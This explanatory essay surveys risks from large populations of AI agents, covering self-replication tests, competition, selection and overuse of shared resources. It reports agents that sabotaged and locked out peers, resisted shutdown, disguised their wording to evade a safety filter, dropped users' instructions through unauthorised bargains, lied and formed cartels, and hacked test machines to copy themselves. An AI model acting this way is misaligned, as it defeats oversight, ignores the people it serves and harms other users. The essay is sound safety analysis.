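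Tests in 2026 came closer to the full task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had models break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and set up a working copy of a model on them. The best success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than itself. A large version of Qwen succeeded in only 6–19% of its own attempts, so the second generation would be much less able than the first. This conflicts with Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows.

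Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate was 9% for the second link in the chain and 6% for the third. If each success adds one agent, a population with a 9% success rate grows only if fewer than 9% of its members stop working per attempt, so the average copy would have to survive for more than 11 attempts. A copy might last that long on a neglected network, but probably not on one with an alert security team.

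Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, used a language model to adapt to each one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports fifteen runs of the worm, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations. It ran on the machines it had taken over, so it needed no commercial AI service. No AI company could have stopped it by closing an account, which removes one cause of losses in the terms of the model.

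However, the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the runs give little idea of how fast defenders would remove copies elsewhere. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, also noted that the worm had ready-made tools for the copying step. Even with these tools, he put the success rate of a full attack at about 37%.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether AI models could replicate on cheap household devices. They work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it takes such risks seriously. In their simplified test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Smaller models could do many of the steps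 but made mistakes when doing them all in order. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

One of their results is particularly relevant to the idea of a critical size. 华尔街见闻 reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier ones about problems they had met, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45% to as much as 84%, although the model itself had not improved. Crawley and Tanaka's second version assumes this sort of shared learning, but the result shows a benefit from experience passed down over time, not from more agents working at once.

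A population on household devices would also be slow and weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would take a day or more to make. The researchers' example of a large network is Kimwolf, over two million hijacked devices that together would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. Zhou and Freeman estimate that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of a mid-sized model, which together would write 80,000 tokens a second. That is as much as 1,600 agents in a data centre would write at the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier for a typical agent.

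Larger models would be more capable but harder to move. Watkins, an expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently feasibly replicate because of the resources it would need. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably attract attention, according to the article. Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up what they already do.

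Researchers have therefore seen models make working copies of themselves on test networks, and seen those copies make more. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that researchers have not seen a population of AI agents start growing by itself. The existing figures for groups of agents come from tasks other than adding more agents, so nobody knows whether a critical size exists for current models or how close any group is to it.

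### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose two ways to find out when a population of agents could grow by itself. The first is "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. In the ecological version, testers would measure how a group's success at adding agents changes with its size (p(N)), how many more agents the resources it gained could support (κ), and how quickly defenders shut unauthorised agents down (μ). The second is "population pacing", which means increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and keeping deployments below the estimated critical size.

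Developers would have to repeat the work for every new generation of models. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size in the example would fall from 463 to about 90. A company that had safely run 300 of the old agents could exceed the critical size by replacing them with 300 new ones.

The tests would be expensive. Reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs at each group size, so testing groups of 463 would mean starting more than 90,000 agents. Testers could save money by using smaller groups and extrapolating, but a wrong estimate of β would then make their estimate of the critical size badly wrong. They would also have to guess at μ and κ outside the laboratory, where both depend on how well other people protect their computers. Ecology may offer other warning signs that are easier to measure. *The Ecology of AI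 Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

Pacing also works only for agents that somebody controls. OpenAI published cybersecurity results for up to 16 agents but ran about 10,000 on a mathematical problem. It could close that gap by testing larger groups before using them. No company can do the same for an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone can run as many copies as they can pay for. Qwen and GLM-5.2, which made copies in the 2026 tests, are both open-weight.

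## Competition and selection among agents

A population of agents can also do harm without growing. Agents with incompatible jobs may obstruct each other within minutes. Over a longer period, selection may make the most successful agents more common while others disappear. Both are called competition, but they need different remedies. Obstruction usually stops once the owners notice it and separate the agents, but selection can continue among agents that never meet, as long as people or programs keep copying the successful ones.

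### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The clearest evidence of obstruction comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None of the copies initially knew about the others. The instructions were harmless, and a copy working alone could presumably have followed them without trouble.

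Copies of every model that Anthropic tried soon treated one another's changes as deliberate interference. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own software so the others would leave it alone.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted them by how the conflict ended. It counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the earliest models, were settled by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, the most capable model, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

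Anthropic did not find that more capable models are always more peaceful, though these figures may suggest it. Its two Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and negotiated afterwards, and an episode could still end in a truce if the winner gave back the access it had taken. The 98% therefore measures how conflicts ended, not how often agents avoided them. A more capable agent can also use force sooner. Anthropic suspects that it helps to consider what the other agents are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

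A truce can also go against what users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest between their versions of the program and keep the winner. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. The bargain was probably better than four hours of sabotage, but nobody had authorised the agents to make it.

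The conflict is a population-level failure, since an agent working alone would not produce it. But every episode had three agents, so the results don't show whether thirty would fight more or less. The agents also had administrator rights over the shared computer. Most of the lockouts would have been impossible without those rights, which a careful company would not give to three agents with different instructions.

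One unplanned case suggests that agents don't need incompatible goals to fight each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes agents that were solving mathematical problems inside the company. A faulty setup sometimes started them in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning and began to disguise their vocabulary. Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic and found only this one instance, so such fights were very rare there. They might be more common where agents belong to different owners and nobody monitors all of them.

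### Older conflicts between programs

Counting how often agents undo each other's work can greatly overstate how much they conflict. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied much simpler programs, the bots that maintain Wikipedia, in *Even Good Bots Fight*. They found that over ten years a bot on the English edition undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, compared with three times for a human editor undoing other humans. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and concluded that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. For example, when someone renames an article, one bot may correctly replace a link that another bot had correctly made.

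In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed and worked out the cause. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Either rule makes sense against a seller with a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $100 book would take 52 rounds to reach $23 million.

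In the flash crash of May 2010, high-frequency traders' programs rapidly passed futures contracts back and forth, according to the official report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to the traders' holdings. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, which let prices begin to recover without anyone correcting the programs.

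### Arms races in training

The programs in these older cases followed fixed rules. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, opponents adapt to each other, so competition can produce behaviour that no designer intended.

The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight, and seekers earned one for seeing a hider. Neither side earned anything for using the available boxes and ramps. After millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using the ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. Next, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, using a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers had not planned for.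 The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could move.

Competition can teach an agent to beat a particular opponent without making it better in general. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained agents against fixed opponents in simulated physical contests, such as a kicker trying to get a ball past a goalkeeper. Some of these agents learned to win by collapsing in odd positions that made the opponent stumble. The opponents did better when they couldn't see what the other agent was doing. A developer who tested such an agent's general skill would rate it poorly and might miss that it could defeat a particular product used by millions of people.

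These agents were far simpler than today's language models and had huge numbers of rounds to learn from. Their opponents were also always present, whereas most deployed agents don't learn from each encounter. The same pressures could return if AI companies train language models against each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Anderson also warns that training an agent to resist manipulation may make it harder for people to redirect. If several agents share a task and each is rewarded for its contribution, they have a reason to exaggerate what they did and hide their methods from the others. Anthropic has already seen a mild version of this. After it trained Claude to withstand hostile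 agents and gave it business-specific training, the model lied and formed cartels in a business simulation. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

### How selection would work

Natural selection requires that members of a population vary, that some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. None of these conditions requires DNA. An agent's "offspring" might be a copy of its program, or a new agent that a firm sets up with the same instructions because the original did well.

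Suppose that 1% of sales agents have a habit of hiding fees. The habit brings in extra money, so in each cycle of review firms copy these agents 10% more often than the rest. If p is the share of agents with the habit, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows by a factor of 1.1 in each cycle. It starts at 1/99 and has to reach 1 for the habit to be as common as its absence. The number of cycles this takes is

t = ln(99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 48.

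The change is slow at first. After 24 cycles only 9% of the agents hide fees, but after 72 cycles 91% do. If firms review their agents once a month, the 48 cycles in between take four years, and by then the firms will probably have replaced the underlying model several times. If software adjusts the agents' instructions every hour, the same 48 cycles take two days.

A habit also has to be inherited reliably to spread. If a routine update removes the habit from more than about 9% of the agents that have it in each cycle, the habit becomes rarer despite its 10% advantage, because 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. A developer can therefore stop a bad habit from spreading without finding every agent that has it.

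Population size matters because a rare trait has to appear before it can spread, and at first it can easily die out by chance. If ordinary agents leave one successor on average and agents with the trait leave 1.1, with the usual random variation, a line started by a single agent with the trait dies out 82% of the time. Suppose one agent in 100,000 starts out with the trait. A trial of 10,000 agents will probably contain none. A population of a million will contain about ten, and the chance that at least one of their lines survives is about 86%. A trait could therefore be missing from every test and still become common after release.

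### Selfish agents or domesticated ones

The mathematics applies equally to good and bad habits. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that bad habits will usually prevail. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt whichever agents work best and give them more freedom, because checking every decision takes time and money. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and will sometimes lose to it. Successful designs spread as rivals copy them. Even if some developers build agents that put people's interests first, others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete them.

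*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls AI traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish, even if it was only doing what they asked.

Some options can lose money, which weakens the argument that having more options is an advantage. Suppose that breaking the law earns an agent's owner an extra 10% of normal profit per cycle, and that the fine equals 20 cycles' profit. With a 1% chance of being caught each cycle, the fine costs an average of 20% of a cycle's profit, so the law-abiding agent does better. Breaking the law becomes more profitable if the chance falls to 0.25%, because the average cost is then only 5%. Hendrycks mentions agents that would risk getting caught when the fines are smaller than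 the profits, and proposes regulation and other institutions to change such incentives. The argument therefore gives reason to expect selfish agents where enforcement is weak, which is less alarming than expecting them everywhere.

Boudry and Friederich object that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions only in a minimal sense. Mutations in wild animals are blind and mostly small, and animals inherit mainly from their parents, but AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what each will do, and borrow features from rivals' systems. Drexler similarly argues in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* that selection in machine learning acts on a model's parameters and training procedures, whereas in nature it acts on whole organisms that must stay alive to reproduce. AI systems therefore have no comparable history that would have given them a drive to preserve themselves.

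Boudry and Friederich think the breeding of domestic animals is a better comparison. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have mostly refused to breed from dogs that attack people, so competition among dogs to be chosen has made them tamer. Likewise, fierce competition in the market for AI agents could favour obedient ones if customers pay for obedience.

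This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce agents that seek power for themselves, but it is less effective against harms to other people. The same article notes that breeders have selected some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression towards other animals. Customers can select agents in a similar way. If they choose a restaurant assistant that books every table in town, they get an agent that is perfectly obedient to its owner and a nuisance to everyone else. Borrowing features between products makes AI less like wild nature, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because a profitable harmful behavior can spread faster if rivals can copy it directly.

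People who breed AI agents also can't select against faults they don't detect. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding could go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time.

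In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge AI systems by their behavior and that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That record is reassuring about faults that are common or do limited damage. It is less reassuring about an agent that behaves well for years and then fails once at a power company, because developers who learn only from failures would discover the fault after the damage was done.

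Both sides see a danger in agents that escape human control. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs that had "gone feral", reproducing without supervision and competing to survive, could be a grave danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that tame AIs could help hunt feral ones. The two sides now disagree mostly about how close this danger is. Müller and colleagues cite the recent replication tests as a warning, though they acknowledge that the ability to replicate did not evolve. In Zhou and Freeman's test, copies also received useful notes from earlier copies, which is a form of inheritance. Nobody has yet shown that, outside a laboratory, some lines of agents are displacing others without people choosing which ones survive.

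For now, Hendrycks's critics describe the market better, because firms decide which agents to run. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where those firms don't pay for the damage. The boundary between breeding and an open ecosystem may be hard to see in practice, because a company might let software choose which agents to copy and then review those choices less and less often. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for this reason. They propose examining the whole system around a model, since a model that passes every test may run inside software that copies, alters and selects agents by itself.

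### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Selection might also act on groups of agents that cooperate without permission. Anderson argues that such swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them, and gives formation, drift and selection as the mechanisms. The only detailed evidence for these mechanisms comes from the July 2026 incident, and Anderson calls that evidence mixed.

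Formation concerns who starts or joins a swarm. An agent with a large goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. The behavior of OpenAI's agents partly fits this. They seem to have looked for each other mainly after getting stuck, but they were stuck on a cybersecurity test, which is not a large goal. Anderson answers that as agents improve, they will get stuck less often on ordinary work, and those that still need help will increasingly be the ones attempting something very large. That is plausible, though people will probably also give better agents harder ordinary work.

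Drift would happen inside a swarm. If members occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious goals will try hardest to win over the rest, so ambitious goals should spread. The incident counts against this argument, since the swarm kept its original aim of getting the answers to the test. Anderson describes drift as more speculative than formation and notes that nobody knows whether an ambitious goal spreads more easily than a modest one when agents promote both equally hard.

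Selection would act when people or accidents break swarms up. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson infers that the swarms that survive such events will be more persistent and better hidden, "and thus more ambitious". Greater ambition doesn't follow, because an agent can pursue a small goal stubbornly. The incident involved only one swarm, so it doesn't show some swarms outlasting others. To test the idea, researchers would have to start many swarms with goals of different sizes, disrupt them all in the same way and compare the survivors.

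## Contention for shared resources

Agents can also harm one another by using the same limited resource, even if they don't fight or copy anyone. These resources include restaurant tables, bandwidth, computing time, electricity and the attention of people who answer reports. Economists call a resource common when it is hard to keep anyone out and each user leaves less for the rest, and they call its overuse the tragedy of the commons.

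### The cost of numbers alone

In a simple model, N users each decide how much of a resource to take. User i takes x_i, and X is the total that everyone takes. Each unit is worth a − X, so its value falls as total use rises, much as a network slows when traffic grows. User i's return is

x_i(a − X).

Suppose the other users take a total of T. User i then earns x_i(a − T − x_i), which is largest when x_i = (a − T)/2, or half of what the others leave. If every user does this and takes the same amount x, then T = (N − 1)x, and solving for x gives x = a/(N + 1). Total use is Na/(N + 1), each unit is worth a/(N + 1), and the users' total return is Na²/(N + 1)².

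A single planner would use half the resource, X = a/2, because that makes X(a − X) as large as possible, at a²/4. Dividing the selfish total by the planner's total gives the share of the best possible return that survives:

4N/(N + 1)².

*Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter on game theory, derives the same totals for a = 1. One user gets 100% of the possible return, two together get 89%, ten get 33% and a hundred get 4%. Returns fall because each user gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only its own share of the slowdown.

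This failure arises only when more than one user shares the resource, since a user alone takes exactly the right amount. But the damage doesn't require a huge population. Six users already lose half the value, and going from a hundred users to a billion may lose only the last 4%.

N in this formula is the number of independent decision makers, which may be much smaller than the number of agents. If a company directs 10,000 agents to get the most for the company as a whole, the agents count as one user. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a similar arrangement, in which leaders decide for separate populations that share one resource. In this model, the resource declines as the number of populations grows, although under some conditions it never runs out.

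The damage also depends on what else the users could do. In another game from the same chapter, each player either uses the resource or earns a fixed 0.1 elsewhere, and each of m users earns 1.1 − 0.1m. The group does best with five users, but selfish players keep joining until there are nine or ten. An eleventh user would earn nothing, which is less than the 0.1 available elsewhere, so increasing the number of players from ten to a thousand does no further damage.

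Overuse can also benefit some people. Almost the same algebra describes companies deciding how much of a product to make. When they "overuse" the market, they push the price down towards the cost of production. The companies lose but their customers gain, and the customers gain more as the number of companies grows.

### What similarity adds

The formula describes a resource that gets gradually worse. Many computer systems instead work well up to a limit and then fail, so their reliability depends on how often too many users arrive at once.

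Suppose 100 agents share a system that can serve 60 at once, and each requests access half the time, so average demand is 50. If the agents decide independently, more than 60 request access about 2% of the time. If they all act alike, average demand is still 50, but either all 100 request access or none do, so the system is overloaded half the time.

Copies of one model tend to act alike because they share their training and often their instructions, but they don't always make the same choice. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured this with a minority game, in which 11 agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. They mixed copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Flash-Lite and told every agent which side had won each of the last three rounds. From the choices of a single Pro agent, they estimated that it would favor one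 side after any given history, picking that side about 74% of the time. The Flash-Lite agents chose nearly at random.

The next table applies that figure to the overload example, on the assumption that the shared preference leans towards asking for access half the time and towards holding back the other half.

| Agents | Room for | Overload if independent | Overload if each follows a shared preference 74% of the time | Overload if all act alike |
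|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 600 | less than one in a billion | 50% | 50% |

If agents act independently and capacity grows in proportion to their number, a larger population overloads a shared resource much less often, because individual fluctuations cancel out. Even loose similarity between agents removes this benefit. When 100 agents each follow a shared preference 74% of the time, overloads are about as frequent as with perfect copies, though smaller, because about 74 agents request the resource at once instead of 100.

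In the minority game, similarity also cancelled the advantage of the better model. Agents scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A lone Pro agent averaged 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six averaged 0.33 points less. Six of 11 is a majority, so whenever all six made the same choice, they all lost. A group of only Pro agents lost 0.40 points per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for a group of only Flash-Lite agents.

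Chong and colleagues call this a pilot, with one pair of models and at most three runs of each setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also gave every agent a private random number that it could use like a coin flip. The Pro agents became less alike in two of the three mixtures where this could be measured, but they didn't regain their advantage, and few choices followed the number. Giving agents a random number is evidently not enough if they tend to reason their way to an answer instead of using it.

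### The capacity-to-population ratio

The room available per agent may matter more than the number of agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them, and varied C from one to six. Each agent's language model predicted demand from recent rounds, and software turned the prediction into a probability of trying. Agents learned by adjusting one number that determined how far they followed their model's prediction or did the opposite.

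Johnson compared five versions, which added learning, different models and a tendency to form groups. When the resource had room for less than about half the agents, the simplest version overloaded it least. Agents that learned did worse, and identical ones did worst because they could all herd together. When the resource had room for more than about half, the order reversed, and mixed agents that learned brought overload close to zero. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents, which suggests that the ratio of capacity to number of agents (C/N) matters more than the number of agents, at least in small groups.

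Johnson concludes from this that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give the cars identical, cheap software, but with five charging points it should invest in different models that learn. The advice to use identical software is consistent with the danger of similarity, because the simplest agents shared a design but each decided at random on its own, so they did not act alike. Johnson had also set their probability of trying for access to C/N, so their average demand matched capacity from the start. The result therefore partly reflects how useful that information is.

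The models in this experiment were tiny (124 million to 410 million parameters) and included GPT-2, released in 2019. Johnson considers them realistic for software that runs on a small device without an internet connection. But they are poor stand-ins for agents that can read a charging station's instructions or arrange to take turns. Johnson also acknowledges that nobody has tested the result on very large, mixed populations.

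Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models, using only three or four agents at a time. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. If each agent had instead chosen at random, going with probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, the system would have been overloaded in about 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, or 31% with four agents and two places. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their comparison of model sizes did not hold everything else constant.

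The comparison with coin flips also reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because the flips served a different aim from the agents' scoring. An agent that stayed away gained a point if the system overloaded and lost one if there was room. If all agents use the system with the same probability, and none can improve its own score by changing that probability, the system overloads 50% of the time with three agents and one place, and 57% with four agents and two places. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore about what the scoring encourages. Only the larger models' result suggests an additional failure to coordinate, and rewarding agents for leaving spare room might have changed both figures.

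### Resources that can grow back

Fish stocks and pastures recover if people leave enough behind. Overusing them now reduces what everyone can take later, including whoever overused them, so even a selfish user has some reason to hold back.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned by trial and error to collect apples in a simple video game. Apples grew back faster when there were others nearby, and did not grow back at all if the area was bare. An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. A group did well for about the first 900 rounds of training, while its members were still clumsy. Then the agents became good at gathering apples and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

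The group later recovered because agents learned to exclude each other rather than show restraint. They could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, and they learned to use it to keep rivals away from scarce apples. This left fewer agents active at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvests were much less sustainable. When they gave it to only one agent out of twelve, that agent defended a small territory and kept it productive while the others exhausted most of the rest.

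Language models can negotiate, which should help them share resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. The five agents can therefore take ten tons each per month indefinitely, but if less than five tons remain, the stock collapses. Each month, the agents catch fish, see what everyone took, and then talk.

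Most of the fifteen models failed, many in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for a full year in 53.3% of runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and agents also did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Adding a greedy newcomer who didn't know the group's habits reduced GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%. These models are very old, so the results are not good evidence of what current agents can do.

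Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the fishery again, this time with eight newer models, and let the agents write their own laws as short programs, test them and vote on them. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a month to survive. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with laws lasted twelve months without any agent starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. The evidence for this difference is weak because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

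The laws helped much less when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month, too little for five agents that needed seven each. No group without laws avoided starvation, and only 2.5% of groups with laws did. Agents often proposed to exile a member so that the rest could live, but across all the games only 1.6% of proposals passed if the preview named who would go. A reserve of 100 tons, which the agents could vote to share out, raised the success rate to 27.5%.

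*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) looked more closely at the point where demand overtakes supply. Four copies of a model each managed a household that made electricity by day and drew on a shared reserve at night. They couldn't communicate and were instructed to keep their own power on. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when half full. The researchers varied the maximum refill rate across 180 runs of 24 rounds each, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

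When the reserve could replace at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh a round, making demand 1.2 times the maximum supply, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They paid for this themselves because they had to buy electricity from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

The households could have avoided this by switching off less urgent appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single policy followed by all four would have preserved the reserve. Purely selfish policies would also have preserved it if each household had given enough weight to later rounds. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, but the experiment doesn't show whether the households planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning greatly reduced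 the problem for Google's model but not for the other two.

The study always used four households, so it measures the effect of pressure on the resource rather than the number of agents, but adding agents can create the same pressure. Each household needed 2.75 kWh from the reserve, so the most generous version, which replaced up to 13.75 kWh, could support exactly five households. A sixth would raise demand to 1.2 times the supply, the ratio at which nearly every run failed. When the researchers reached the same ratio by giving four households greater needs and a fast-refilling reserve, all three models depleted it again.

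### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence on the effect of group size, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. Three small models wrote strategies in words and then turned them into programs. The programs played the games without further help from the models, which made the experiments affordable. Half of the strategies came from instructions to be selfish and half from instructions to serve the group.

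Each of the three games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players could keep a unit or contribute it to a pool, which was doubled and divided among everyone. In the collective risk game, at least half the players had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common resource game, players could harvest lightly or heavily.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and type of instruction used by higher earners. After 2,000 cycles of copying, most groups of 64 did badly. The table gives their total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

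| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% |

Much of this effect comes from a rule in the public goods game that doubled the pool regardless of group size. A player in a group of four got back half of each unit it contributed, while a player in a group of 64 got back about 3%. Contributing still benefited the larger group as a whole, but the contributor lost almost all of what it put in. If the pool had been multiplied by 32 in the larger group, the player would also have got back half.

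Small groups also had an advantage when users copied one another. By chance, some groups of four consisted entirely of cooperative users, and their high earnings made others want to copy them. Chance almost never produces an entirely cooperative group of 64.

The instructions also affected the results. When every strategy came from an instruction to serve the group, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well in the common resource game at every size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about 50% with 64 players, although it had done well in groups of four whatever the mixture of strategies. A developer who chose it after testing only small groups would have missed its weaker performance in large ones.

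Willis and colleagues deliberately left out communication and reputation, and no player could tell who had done what. Their results are a warning about large groups of anonymous agents, such as assistants that share an online service. They don't show that 64 agents with a way to communicate and enforceable rules would fail in the same way.

### Overload outside the games

Even a few agents can overwhelm a shared system if each can act quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

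A few agents could produce that many requests. At 30 requests a second, one program would need about 22 hours, and ten would need a little over two. The queue's rules probably mattered more than the number of agents, because an agent could ask again without penalty and might get ahead of the others by doing so. A queue that recorded each agent's place and notified it when its turn came would remove the reason to keep asking. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such practices, but notes that this would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

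Public websites already have a similar problem with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Most crawlers are not agents, but they show how much load automated users can put on a shared service. According to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, crawlers helped cause a 50% increase in the bandwidth used to download images and other media from Wikimedia, the group of sites that includes Wikipedia. *Mining the commons* dates the increase from January 2024. In a presentation to internet engineers, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots generated 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

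Human readers are cheaper for Wikimedia to serve than crawlers because they tend to want the same pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in several data centres. Crawlers try to collect everything, heise online explains, and their requests for rarely read pages have to go to the central data centre. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, carried the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that its systems could handle sudden crowds of people but that the scale of this automated traffic was unprecedented. Companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have since agreed to pay the Foundation for access.

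Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Willis and colleagues cite cases of crawlers accidentally knocking small code-hosting sites offline while gathering training data. No single request was harmful, and a site that limited requests per visitor might still fail if it had enough visitors, even if each stayed within the limit.

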